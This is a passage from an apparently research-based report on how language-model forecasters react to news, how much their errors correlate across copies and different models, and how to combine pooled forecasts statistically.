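How strongly a model reacts can also depend on whether the news is good or bad. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk of needing ventilation as the evidence about the patient changed. Signs of deterioration moved the estimates more than matched signs of improvement, whether the evidence was weak, moderate or strong. With weak evidence, part of the gap arose because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall, but this did not explain the gap for stronger evidence. With strong evidence, the worsening signs caused the larger proportional change in 67% of comparisons and the improving signs in 27%. Matched signs need not be equally informative in medicine, so the gap doesn't prove a mistake, but it suggests that a single slope may not describe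 a model's response to all news.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found a similar imbalance in economic forecasts. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to play the head of a household or the chief executive of a firm who expected growth of 3% in income or profit. Each model was then told of two 5% shocks, up or down, one to its own income or firm and one to the national economy. In 720 trials, every combination of model and role cut its forecast more after two bad shocks than it raised it after two good ones. As a household, GPT-4o raised its forecast by 4.0 points after two good shocks and cut it by 8.0 after two bad ones.

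Wang and Liu also estimated how much weight each model gave to its old expectation and to the two shocks. In their framework, a correct forecaster's weights should add up to 1. The models' weights added up to between 1.3 and 2.7. Wang and Liu take departures from 1 as evidence of over- or underreaction, but the experiment's design makes that reading doubtful. The old expectation was 3% in every trial, so its estimated weight is the model's average answer divided by 3. The prompt also doesn't make clear whether a shock of 5% is an estimate of next year's growth or a change on top of the expected 3%. DeepSeek-V3 in the role of chief executive answered exactly 8% in all 30 trials with two good shocks, which is sensible if the shock is added to the 3%. The experiment also has no outcome, so nobody can say how far the forecasts should have moved.

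### Headlines and articles

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* found that small language models changed their forecasts of public events too little in response to news. It used 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles, and compared each model's change of forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The six models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three of them had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Their forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. The larger models did better when asked only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or not at all, and the best then agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

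This is evidence of underreaction, but the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Each model read one article, while the crowd had seen everything since the question opened. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so rounding could hide a small change in a forecast. However, the crowd's forecast is an average and may itself lag the news. If it does, a model that moves less than the crowd underreacts by even more than the study suggests.

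Models of about the same size can react far too strongly when they receive several articles. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasters built on Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which only 15% resolved yes. The forecasters searched a news archive, filtered and summarised what they found, and gave the median of five answers. Their average forecast was 20% on questions with no articles and 46% on questions with three to five. Heavily covered subjects may really be more likely to produce a yes, so Lu and Zhang also added five articles that covered the topic without favouring either answer. The average forecast still rose by 3 to 7 points, and the Brier scores got worse.

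These small forecasters responded to the amount of news as well as its content. The basic Qwen version's Brier score worsened from 0.159 without articles to 0.250 with them, while a constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127. Deliberately false articles moved the forecasts much further than neutral ones. The neutral articles changed only the amount of coverage, so their effect points to a drift toward yes rather than hedging toward 50%. An average near 50% doesn't distinguish the two, because most of these questions resolve no and either drift would raise the average.

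In the same study, Lu and Zhang ran the basic Qwen forecaster twice on the same questions. Sampling noise alone made the two answers differ by 6 points on average, although each was already a median of five. In 12% of cases, it moved the answer across 50%.

### Agents that follow events for weeks

An agent in real use may revise the same forecast many times, and its earlier answer then becomes part of what it reads. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studied this by replaying the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 day by day. Five agents could search the articles published up to the simulated date, choose which of 330 questions to work on, and revise their forecasts at any time. The questions did not list possible answers, so the agents had to name the outcomes and give their probabilities. The models were GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6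 Plus, and all the events happened after their training data ended.

GPT 5.5 was the most accurate, and its leading answer was right for 24.8% of the questions. The same model got 31.2% right when it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome, and 17.9% without any of the news that arrived during the simulation. Updating day by day therefore gained 6.9 points, only about half of the 13.3 points gained by answering from scratch with the news. Part of the shortfall may come from changing old answers too little. But the agent that started from scratch also worked on one question at a time, while the agent that updated daily divided its attention among hundreds, so some of its forecasts may have gone stale because it never returned to them.

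A second experiment by Goel and colleagues better isolates the tendency to cling to earlier forecasts. They started all five agents from the poor opening forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus. On their scale, making no forecasts scores 0, and forecasts that are worse than none score below 0. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved, but none of the three had reached 0 by the end, although each reached a positive score when it started from its own forecasts. This happened even though the agents were told of their bad scores as questions resolved. Goel and colleagues conclude that agents stay anchored to a bad starting point. The agents' notes may contribute to this, since the agents sometimes treated explanations they had written earlier as established facts.

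In early trials, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents made forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead day after day without looking at the news, until the researchers added prompts that encouraged updates. GLM 5.1 revised its forecasts least and performed poorly. GPT 5.5's forecasts often moved in step with Polymarket and were sometimes ahead of it, for example on the Super Bowl. On the election of Nepal's prime minister, GPT 5.5 made reasonable revisions a little late, partly because the archive contained no social media posts. An agent can't make up for stale sources by giving more weight to what it reads.

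All three models in that test did worse without their notes. When a search returned weak or old evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier estimate, while agents without them started over and moved too far toward a plausible story. Notes can therefore protect an agent from overreacting, but they can also keep it from correcting a mistake.

GPT 5.5 wasn't hedging. Among its wrong final answers, 27% had a probability of at least 50%, and 9% had at least 75%. GLM 5.1 seemed more cautious, with only 4% of its wrong answers above 50%, but it also revised less than the others, so the low figure could reflect either caution or outdated forecasts.

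*History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes failures of Claude Opus 4.6 that show how a model can cling to an established pattern. In one case, an agent gave a 95% chance that the European Union would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between mid-October and the end of 2025. The EU had done so every two or three months that year, but a large package in September had just completed the work, and no further amendment followed. The agent found in its research that the package might reduce the need for more action, but dismissed this because a pause would break the pattern. A second run also gave 95%, so the first forecast was not a sampling accident.

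In another case, an agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout had not reached that level since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. The agent had relied on a long record of less competitive races, even though one candidate was mobilising people whom the primary system had shut out.

A third case looks more like overreaction, though FutureSearch presents it as the same failing. After the Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, an agent put the chance of a fall of at least 8% by the end of the year at 85%. It extended a short trend, much as Qwen3-32B did with stock returns, and gave too little weight to an election six days away that could reverse it. The peso rose about 10% after the election, and the fall by the end of the year was about 5%. FutureSearch picked these cases from its failures, so they don't show how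 common the error is, although the post's author has seen too much reliance on past patterns more often than too little.

### Live economic forecasts

Economic statistics make it easier to distinguish a forecaster that lacks the news from one that mishandles it. For *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 to forecast American inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. The model had no web access, and its forecasts hardly changed over those 14 months. Its forecasts for the coming year started at about the same level whenever it made them, and ran parallel to each other.

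For the current month, the model's mean squared error was 0.080, about seven times the 0.011 of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimate. The model got the direction of the monthly change wrong 54% of the time, compared with 15% for the Cleveland estimate. Its forecasts were stale because it never received the relevant reports, which is different from underreacting to them. A regression on its small random revisions could easily have suggested overreaction.

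The same model looked much more responsive in a test on past data. When it was prompted to forecast as if from earlier months, starting in 2019, its forecasts followed the rise and fall of inflation well until April 2023, around the end of its training data. Its mean squared error in that period was only about twice the Cleveland Fed's. But some of its forecasts dated May 2021 put inflation a year later at 8.6%, close to the actual 8.5%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. Alam and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model remembered the outcome, and such memory makes a model with stale forecasts look responsive to news.

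The model also received the top ten results of a web search. Its forecasts then moved more but did not clearly become more accurate. So fresh information may keep a model's forecasts from being out of date without ensuring that it adjusts them by the right amount.

Agents that run their own searches do react to news. The live test by Zhao and colleagues included four, running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. GPT-5's estimate of inflation for March 2026 stood at about 2.7% until 8 April, when it jumped to about 3% within a few hours. It then stayed close to the figure published two days later. On the morning of the jump, a report had shown a larger fall in petrol stocks than expected, and that afternoon the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. A forecaster that ignored new information would have stayed at 2.7%, but this single case can't show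 that GPT-5 usually moves by the right amount.

In a later test in July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates with the consensus of professional forecasters. The official figures differed from the consensus by 0.62 on average, in units of each indicator's typical surprise. The model's estimates differed from it by 0.97, and they were on the same side of the consensus as the official figure only 38% of the time. Since no forecaster can foresee every surprise, the model's estimates should have been closer to the consensus than the official figures were. The model therefore gave too much weight to its own research.

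A team of three agents built on the same model, with one searching and another independently checking the result, departed from the consensus by only 0.26 and was on the correct side 54% of the time. It was the only version of the agent that did slightly better than the consensus. These figures measure distance from other forecasters, not changes over time, so they can't replace the individual coefficient, though trusting one's own evidence too much would affect both.

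### Whether newer models differ

None of these studies ran the same test on several generations of models, so it is hard to separate improvements in the models from changes in their tasks and tools. GPT-5's forecasts followed the inflation news in 2026, while GPT-4 Turbo's had not moved in 2024, but GPT-5 could search the web. Most of the evidence on headlines and articles comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than those serious operators would choose.

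Stronger models still overreact to single results, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did in October 2026. They also still cling to a starting forecast. GPT 5.5 started with much better forecasts than Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, but when Goel and colleagues gave all three the same bad starting point, they recovered by about the same amount. Evidence that leading models hedge toward 50% is weaker, because the apparent caution in those studies has other explanations.

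A pool may therefore contain some models that overreact and others that underreact. Suppose all members see the same evidence, and half move their forecasts 50% too far while the other half move theirs only half as far as they should. The average forecast moves the right distance, and the consensus coefficient is zero. A single regression on all the individual forecasts gives a slope of −0.2, a mild overreaction that describes neither group. Separate regressions give −0.33 for the first group and +1 for the second, so an operator should calculate each agent's coefficient before drawing conclusions about the pool.

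## How much AI forecasters share with one another

The explanation of why averages lag assumed that each forecaster's noise is independent. That assumption fits economists at forty institutions better than it fits a pool of language models, which may be copies of one model. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and find many of the same articles when they search. Shared noise does not cancel in the average, and if there is enough of it, the average overreacts too.

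### When part of the noise is common

Suppose the numbers stay as they were. The true change x has a variance of 1, the noise in each signal has a variance of 1.5, and an overreacting member passes on 0.6 of its signal when it should pass on 0.4. But now a share λ (lambda) of the noise variance comes from something that affects every member alike, such as a misleading article that they have all read:

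s_i = x + c + e_i.

The common noise c has a variance of 1.5λ, and the member's own noise e_i has a variance of 1.5(1 − λ).

For a single member, nothing changes. Its signal is as noisy as before, whoever else has the same noise, so the correct gain is still 0.4 and the individual coefficient is −0.33 for every λ. In the average of a very large pool, the members' own noise cancels but the common noise remains. The average moves by 0.6(x + c), which gives

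consensus coefficient = 1/(0.6(1 + 1.5λ)) − 1.

If a quarter of the noise is common, the coefficient is 1/0.825 − 1 = +0.21, less than a third of its value without common noise. The table's last column shows the same pool when its members use the correct gain.

| Common share of noise (λ) | 5 members | 20 members | Very large pool | Very large pool, correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.28 | +0.55 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
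| 0.25 | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.82 |
| 0.44 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.43 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

When the common share is about 0.44, the lag and the overreaction cancel out. Above that, the average overreacts however many members are added. If members use the correct gain, their average never overreacts, and its lag disappears only when they share everything.

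The change comes from the covariance between one member's error and another member's revision. With independent noise this covariance was +0.24, and once the pool had three members, these positive terms outweighed the −0.30 covariance between each member's error and its own revision. With common noise, the covariance between members is 0.24 − 0.54λ. The members all overreact to the same noise, so one member's revision starts to predict the others' errors the way it predicts its own.

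Bordalo and colleagues proved a related result in Corollary 1 of their paper. When a larger share of the same total evidence is public, the individual coefficient stays the same and the consensus coefficient falls. The corollary measures evidence by its precision (1 divided by the noise variance) and applies when θ is in the range where the average already lagged.

In the one-update model, λ equals the public share of the precision. Suppose every member sees a private report and a public statistic, each with a noise variance of 3. The best combination gives them equal weight, so its noise variance is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, as before. Half of that variance comes from the statistic, whose noise is common to everyone, so λ is 0.5 and the consensus coefficient of a very large pool is −0.05.

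Average forecasts of interest rates lag less than most others, and Bordalo and colleagues use the corollary to suggest that this is because everyone can see market prices. A pool of language models can have common noise even without a public signal. If two copies of a model read different articles and misjudge both in the same way, their noise is partly common even though their evidence is private.

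### Repeated runs of one model

Forecasts are least independent when they come from running one model many times on the same prompt. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how little a pool of such answers gains from size. It used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions, and the researchers measured each error in powers of ten.

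Two answers by the same model had errors that correlated at 0.91 across questions. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had been independent and right on average. The thirty answers did vary independently, but around a wrong value, and taking their mean, median or another common average doesn't remove this shared error.

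When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, the answers from repeated runs spread out about four times as much, but the error of their average changed by about 1% at most. An operator who sees a wide range of answers from one model could therefore easily mistake sampling noise for varied evidence. The study used fairly small models without search or extended reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

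A common way to express such results is the effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

forecasters with uncorrelated errors. As N grows, this number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.91 no number of runs is worth more than 1.1 independent forecasters.

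*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found the same ceiling in a simulated betting market. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on the answers to quiz questions about common misconceptions. Their errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with between 5 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one copy answering alone.

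Researchers traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion, while accuracy also rose. If this holds for forecasting, training that makes a model more useful on its own may also reduce the benefit of averaging its copies. Quiz questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the effect, because they target mistakes common in the models' training text.

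### Different models on the same evidence

Different models share less of their error than copies of one model do, but they still share a lot. In the Fermi study, the errors of two different models correlated at 0.59. In separate tests by Begin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 for different models and 0.68 for copies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models judging texts, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

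Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied real forecasting questions, 113 of them from a Metaculus bot tournament. They gave five models the same evidence, so only the models differed. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts very close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, mixing GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's scored at most 0.6 points higher than the better of the two models alone.

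Grok 4 was the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best team of five forecasts, then repeated the search with each model left out. Leaving out Grok 4 worsened the best team's score by 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. They chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and calculated no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact gaps. They also measured the similarity of forecasts, not of errors. Accurate forecasters with the same evidence ought to agree, so similar forecasts do not prove that models make the same mistakes.

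Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions, with some background and no access to search, and measured their errors. The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed this. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single oracle with noise, and puts their effective number of independent forecasters at about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.2.

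Part of that correlation is luck, however. Suppose the best possible forecast for every question is 50%, and two forecasters each miss it by about 10 points, in unrelated ways. Half of the events happen, and each outcome makes both forecasters wrong by about 50 points in the same direction, so their errors correlate at 0.96. This also makes it hard to compare Spiro's 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for people, which comes from different questions.

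Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, and the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If the crowd's score was entirely due to luck that affected every forecaster equally, removing it lowers the average correlation to about 0.5. Some of the remaining correlation comes from shared ignorance, because the crowd had followed the news while none of the models could search for it. The models also overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not include this shared bias, and averaging the three models does not remove it.

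| Who made the forecasts or answers | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Fermi problems | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | Quiz questions | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Fermi problems | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Different models (Begin and colleagues) | Quiz questions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
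| Different models (Spiro) | Forecasts, no search | 0.77, or about 0.5 without luck | 1.3, or about 1.8 |

These correlations are between errors in single answers, and the one-update model relates them to the lag. With the same numbers as before, the correlation between two members' errors is (0.16 + 0.54λ)/0.70. This equals 0.23 when all noise is private (λ = 0) and 0.57 when λ is 0.44, where the consensus coefficient is zero. Errors from copies of one model correlate well above this 0.57 threshold, so an average of copies should overreact if each copy does. Estimates for different models fall on both sides of it, so they don't show whether a mixed pool would lag or overreact. The threshold also depends on θ and the amount of noise, which nobody has measured for such a pool.

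### Agents that search separately

Separate searches should make agents more independent, since each can find something the others miss. The gain depends on how much the searches overlap, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends that tests of several agents report this overlap as well as the variety of models.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. The researchers saved up to 20 documents for each of 250 resolved Polymarket questions. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini made forecasts, discussed them and forecast again. In one version, all three read every document. In the other, all three read the more relevant half, and each remaining document went to only one of them.

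The agents with different documents had a Brier score of 0.165, compared with 0.182 for those that read everything. Always forecasting the share of questions that resolved yes would have scored 0.178. Among the agents that read everything, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. The agents with different documents converged much less.

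Part of this difference came from what the agents told one another. Those that read everything had also seen each other's probabilities, while those with different documents had exchanged only arguments and sources. When Li and colleagues hid the probabilities from the agents that read everything, their score improved to 0.165, the same as that of the agents with different documents. On a second set of 231 questions, splitting the documents still helped after this change, with a score of 0.221 compared with 0.243 when every agent read everything, so private evidence does seem to help. Before any discussion, the agents disagreed about equally in both versions, which suggests that giving copies of one model different documents did little by itself to spread out their forecasts.

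Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also tried to compare shared and private evidence, using 202 Metaculus questions. They took three pieces of information about each question from comments on the site, then either gave all three to every agent in a group or gave each agent a different one. The extra information did not make forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment could not measure how much private evidence helps. Discussion improved accuracy by about 4% in groups of three different models that all had the same information. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing, perhaps because copies have little to learn from each other.

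In both experiments, researchers supplied the agents' evidence. Agents that run their own searches probably share more evidence than the researchers intended for the agents in the experiments, because searches on the same question tend to return the same top articles.

### When everyone can see the price

For many questions, the most useful information an agent can find is a betting market's price. ForecastBench gives systems on its main leaderboard the market price for its market questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

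*The copier line* looked for the same pattern across the whole benchmark. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and 9 had one above 0.99. For one of the leading entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a point of a price. This resemblance does not prove copying, because a good forecaster and a good market should agree. Close matches are also likely on this benchmark because half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

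Seeing the market price can improve every AI forecaster in a pool and still make their forecasts less varied. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. If every forecaster copies the price, each one's slope and the slope of their average equal the slope of the price, whatever the size of the pool, so the pool lags or overreacts exactly as the market does.

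The average can also lag because the price the models see is old. ForecastBench records the price ten days before forecasts are due. Prices from the due date had a Brier score of 0.077, while the older prices that models saw had a score of 0.084 (lower is better). Averaging forecasts that repeat the old price can't recover the ten days of news it misses.

AI forecasters that do their own searches may still end up relying on the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster with the market and with human superforecasters on Federal Reserve decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and it wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If several forecasters find the same tracker, it adds only one piece of evidence to their pool.

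*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but that their combined forecast was more accurate than the market's alone. The system must have used information that the market price did not reflect, or made errors that partly offset the market's.

### When people ask the same model

People who consult the same model also receive a shared signal. Suppose the members of a crowd make unrelated errors with a variance of 1, and a model makes errors, unrelated to theirs, with a variance of 0.5. If everyone averages their own forecast with the model's, each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. In a crowd of 20, however, the variance of the average rises from 0.05 to 0.0125 + 0.125 = 0.14, because the model's error is in everyone's forecast and does not cancel. With these numbers, consulting the model makes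 the crowd's average more accurate if the crowd has fewer than six people, and less accurate if it has more than six.

Other research is consistent with this. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could harm the crowd's performance. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT made people's stories more creative but more alike.

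Spiro tested whether this had already happened on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards what the language models would have said, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd's new forecast and the models' forecasts both tend to be closer to the truth than the crowd's old one, so the crowd could have moved that way by following the news.

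Once Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the models' estimated influence on the crowd was small. If the models' forecast was 10 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by an extra 0.23 points. The confidence interval ran from −0.27 to +0.73 points, so the data are consistent with either no influence or a modest one. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that it would need about 500 questions.

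The study's design also limits the result, because Spiro did not know who had used a language model. The AI forecasts came from models released in 2024 or later, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The second forecast came only about two months after the launch, when many forecasters had probably not changed how they worked. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the site reports a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few people who copied a model would hardly move the median. The study therefore leaves open whether AI advice affects less expert crowds today.

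Spiro then compared the average errors of the crowd and the models in five subject areas, to see whether people had begun to make the models' mistakes. The errors already correlated at 0.87 before ChatGPT, and the correlation afterwards was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from human writing. But a correlation across only five subjects can change a great deal by chance, and a test showed that this change could easily be random. If Spiro is right, a model added to a human crowd would share some of the crowd's errors even if nobody in the crowd had ever consulted it.

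### Measuring what a pool shares

An operator can measure sharing from the agents' forecasts, the documents they read and the outcomes. The most direct test is the two-draw regression, run on two different agents instead of two draws from one agent. In the one-update model, its slope is the consensus coefficient of a very large pool of agents like these two. With λ at 0.25, for example, the covariance between one agent's error and the other's revision is 0.105 and the covariance between their revisions is 0.495, so the slope is +0.21. An operator with only five agents can average the covariances over all pairs and learn whether a much larger pool would lag. Luck and sampling noise make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because neither links one agent's error to another agent's revision.

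The reading log gives a second estimate of λ. Li and colleagues show that if every document carries an independent error of the same size, and each agent takes a simple average of what it reads, the correlation between two agents' errors from reading equals the share of their documents that they have in common. That share is the estimate of λ. If two agents read twelve documents each and three are the same, λ is 0.25.

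The overlap usually understates λ. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency report are one source, so the operator should count original sources. Agents may also misread different documents in the same way. Suppose their errors about the nine documents that each reads alone correlate at 0.5. The common share is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.63, and the slope of a very large pool changes from +0.21 to −0.14. If the log predicts a lag but the slope between agents shows overreaction, the agents probably share mistakes that come from the models.

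The effective number describes how much the pool gains in accuracy from its size. Suppose a pool has twelve agents, which are three models run four times each. The errors of two runs of the same model correlate at 0.9 and those of two different models at 0.6, close to the Fermi results. Of the 66 pairs of agents, 18 are two runs of one model and 48 are different models, so the average correlation is

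(18 × 0.9 + 48 × 0.6)/66 = 0.68.

The effective number of independent forecasters is 12/(1 + 11 × 0.68) = 1.4. Running each model eight times would leave it at 1.4, and using twelve different models would raise it only to 1.6.

For forecasts of events, the operator should also allow for luck. Suppose each agent has a Brier score of 0.16 and no bias, and a strong outside forecaster scores 0.08 on the same questions. With an average correlation of 0.68, the agents' errors have an average covariance of 0.68 × 0.16 = 0.109. If the outside forecaster's 0.08 is all luck, subtracting it from both the covariance and the variance leaves a correlation of 0.029/0.08 = 0.36, and the effective number rises to 2.4. Without a strong outside forecaster, the uncorrected 1.4 is a lower limit.

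A pool's forecasts can contain a lot of information even when its effective number is low. In the one-update model, a very large pool with purely private noise is worth only 4.4 independent forecasters, because its members all miss the same part of the change. Moving the average further from the starting point would remove all of its error. If the members instead share all their noise, the pool is worth one forecaster, and the best adjustment would reduce the average squared error only from 0.70 to 0.60.

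## How to combine the forecasts

In the one-update model, averaging ten overreacting forecasters cuts the average squared error from 0.70 to 0.21, but averaging a million only cuts it to 0.16. Averaging cancels the forecasters' separate noise, but not their common pull toward the starting point or any noise they share. If a quarter of the noise is common to all of them, averaging ten only cuts the error to 0.34.

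### Counting the prior once per member

Suppose that before anyone looks at the evidence, a bill has a 20% chance of passing, or odds of 1:4. Three agents each find a different, independent piece of evidence, and each piece triples the odds. Each agent correctly arrives at 3:4, or 43%, so their average is also 43%. But someone with all three pieces would triple the odds three times, to 27:4, and forecast 87%.

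Multiplying the agents' odds doesn't work either. It gives 27:64, or 30%, because it counts the 1:4 prior three times, once in each agent's odds. Dividing out the two extra copies gives 27:4 again. On the log-odds scale, the three forecasts add up to three priors and three pieces of evidence. Averaging divides this total by three, leaving one prior and one piece of evidence when there should be one prior and three pieces.

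An operator can avoid the problem by combining the evidence instead of the forecasts. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It first sets a prior, either from historical data or by asking a language model that sees no evidence. A language model then reads each document separately and judges how strongly it supports each possible outcome, without giving a forecast. Before combining these judgments, the system groups documents that go back to the same source and keeps one from each group. A fixed formula then combines the judgments with the prior, counting the prior only once.

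On one set of tasks where every method had the same evidence, this system had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.239 for a linear opinion pool, which averages probabilities, and 0.269 for a model that read all the documents at once. The system's score worsened to 0.230 without the grouping of documents and to 0.281 without the prior. The method assumes that documents from different sources are independent, and it requires the documents themselves, so an operator who has only the final forecasts has to average them in some way.

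### Weights that minimise the error

If some forecasters are better than others, a weighted average can beat a plain one. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the standard theory to a 1969 paper by the economists Bates and Granger, who worked out the weights that make the variance of the combined error as small as possible. For two forecasters A and B, the weight on A is

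w = (V_B − C)/(V_A + V_B − 2C),

and B gets the rest, 1 − w. V_A and V_B are the variances of the two forecasters' errors, and C is the covariance between them.

Suppose A's errors have a variance of 1 and B's have a variance of 2. If the errors are unrelated, A gets a weight of 2/3 and the combined error has a variance of 0.67, which is lower than A's. The table shows how this changes when the two forecasters share more of their error.

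| Covariance of the errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.93 | 1.35 |

When the covariance is 1, B adds nothing to A. Above 1, B helps again, but only with a negative weight, because it makes the same errors as A but larger. When B is above A, A is probably too high as well, and the best forecast is below both. Equal weights do worse than A alone in the last two rows, so adding a weak forecaster can hurt even when its weight looks modest.

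The same method works for larger pools, using the covariances between all pairs of members. It assumes that every forecast is right on average and that the error variances stay the same over time. Under these assumptions, the combined forecast is never less accurate than the best member.

These weights always add up to 1, so they don't remove the lag. In the one-update model, all members are equally accurate, so the best weighted average is the plain average. With ten members, it still has a consensus coefficient of +0.45. Removing the lag requires extremizing, which the next section covers.

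### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An operator has to estimate the variances and covariances from past errors. Weights based on these estimates often do worse than equal weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. They also cite a study of GDP growth and unemployment forecasts in which few of the many schemes tested beat the simple average.

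Suppose that A's and B's errors are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weight on A is 0.545, which gives a combined variance of 0.5455, compared with 0.55 for equal weights. The gain is less than 1%. Estimating the weight from T past questions adds roughly 0.5455/T to the variance because of estimation error, which cancels the gain at 120 questions. With fewer questions, the operator should expect equal weights to do better. If B's variance is 2, the gain is much larger, and estimating the weight breaks even at about eight questions.

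The simple average can beat weights estimated from data if the best weights are close to equal, an explanation that *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits to Smith and Wallis (2009). *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights can end up further from the best weights than equal weights are, and that the best weights may change over time. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes part of the puzzle to the statistical tests, because uncertainty about the underlying forecasts can hide even a large difference between two combinations that differ only in their weights.

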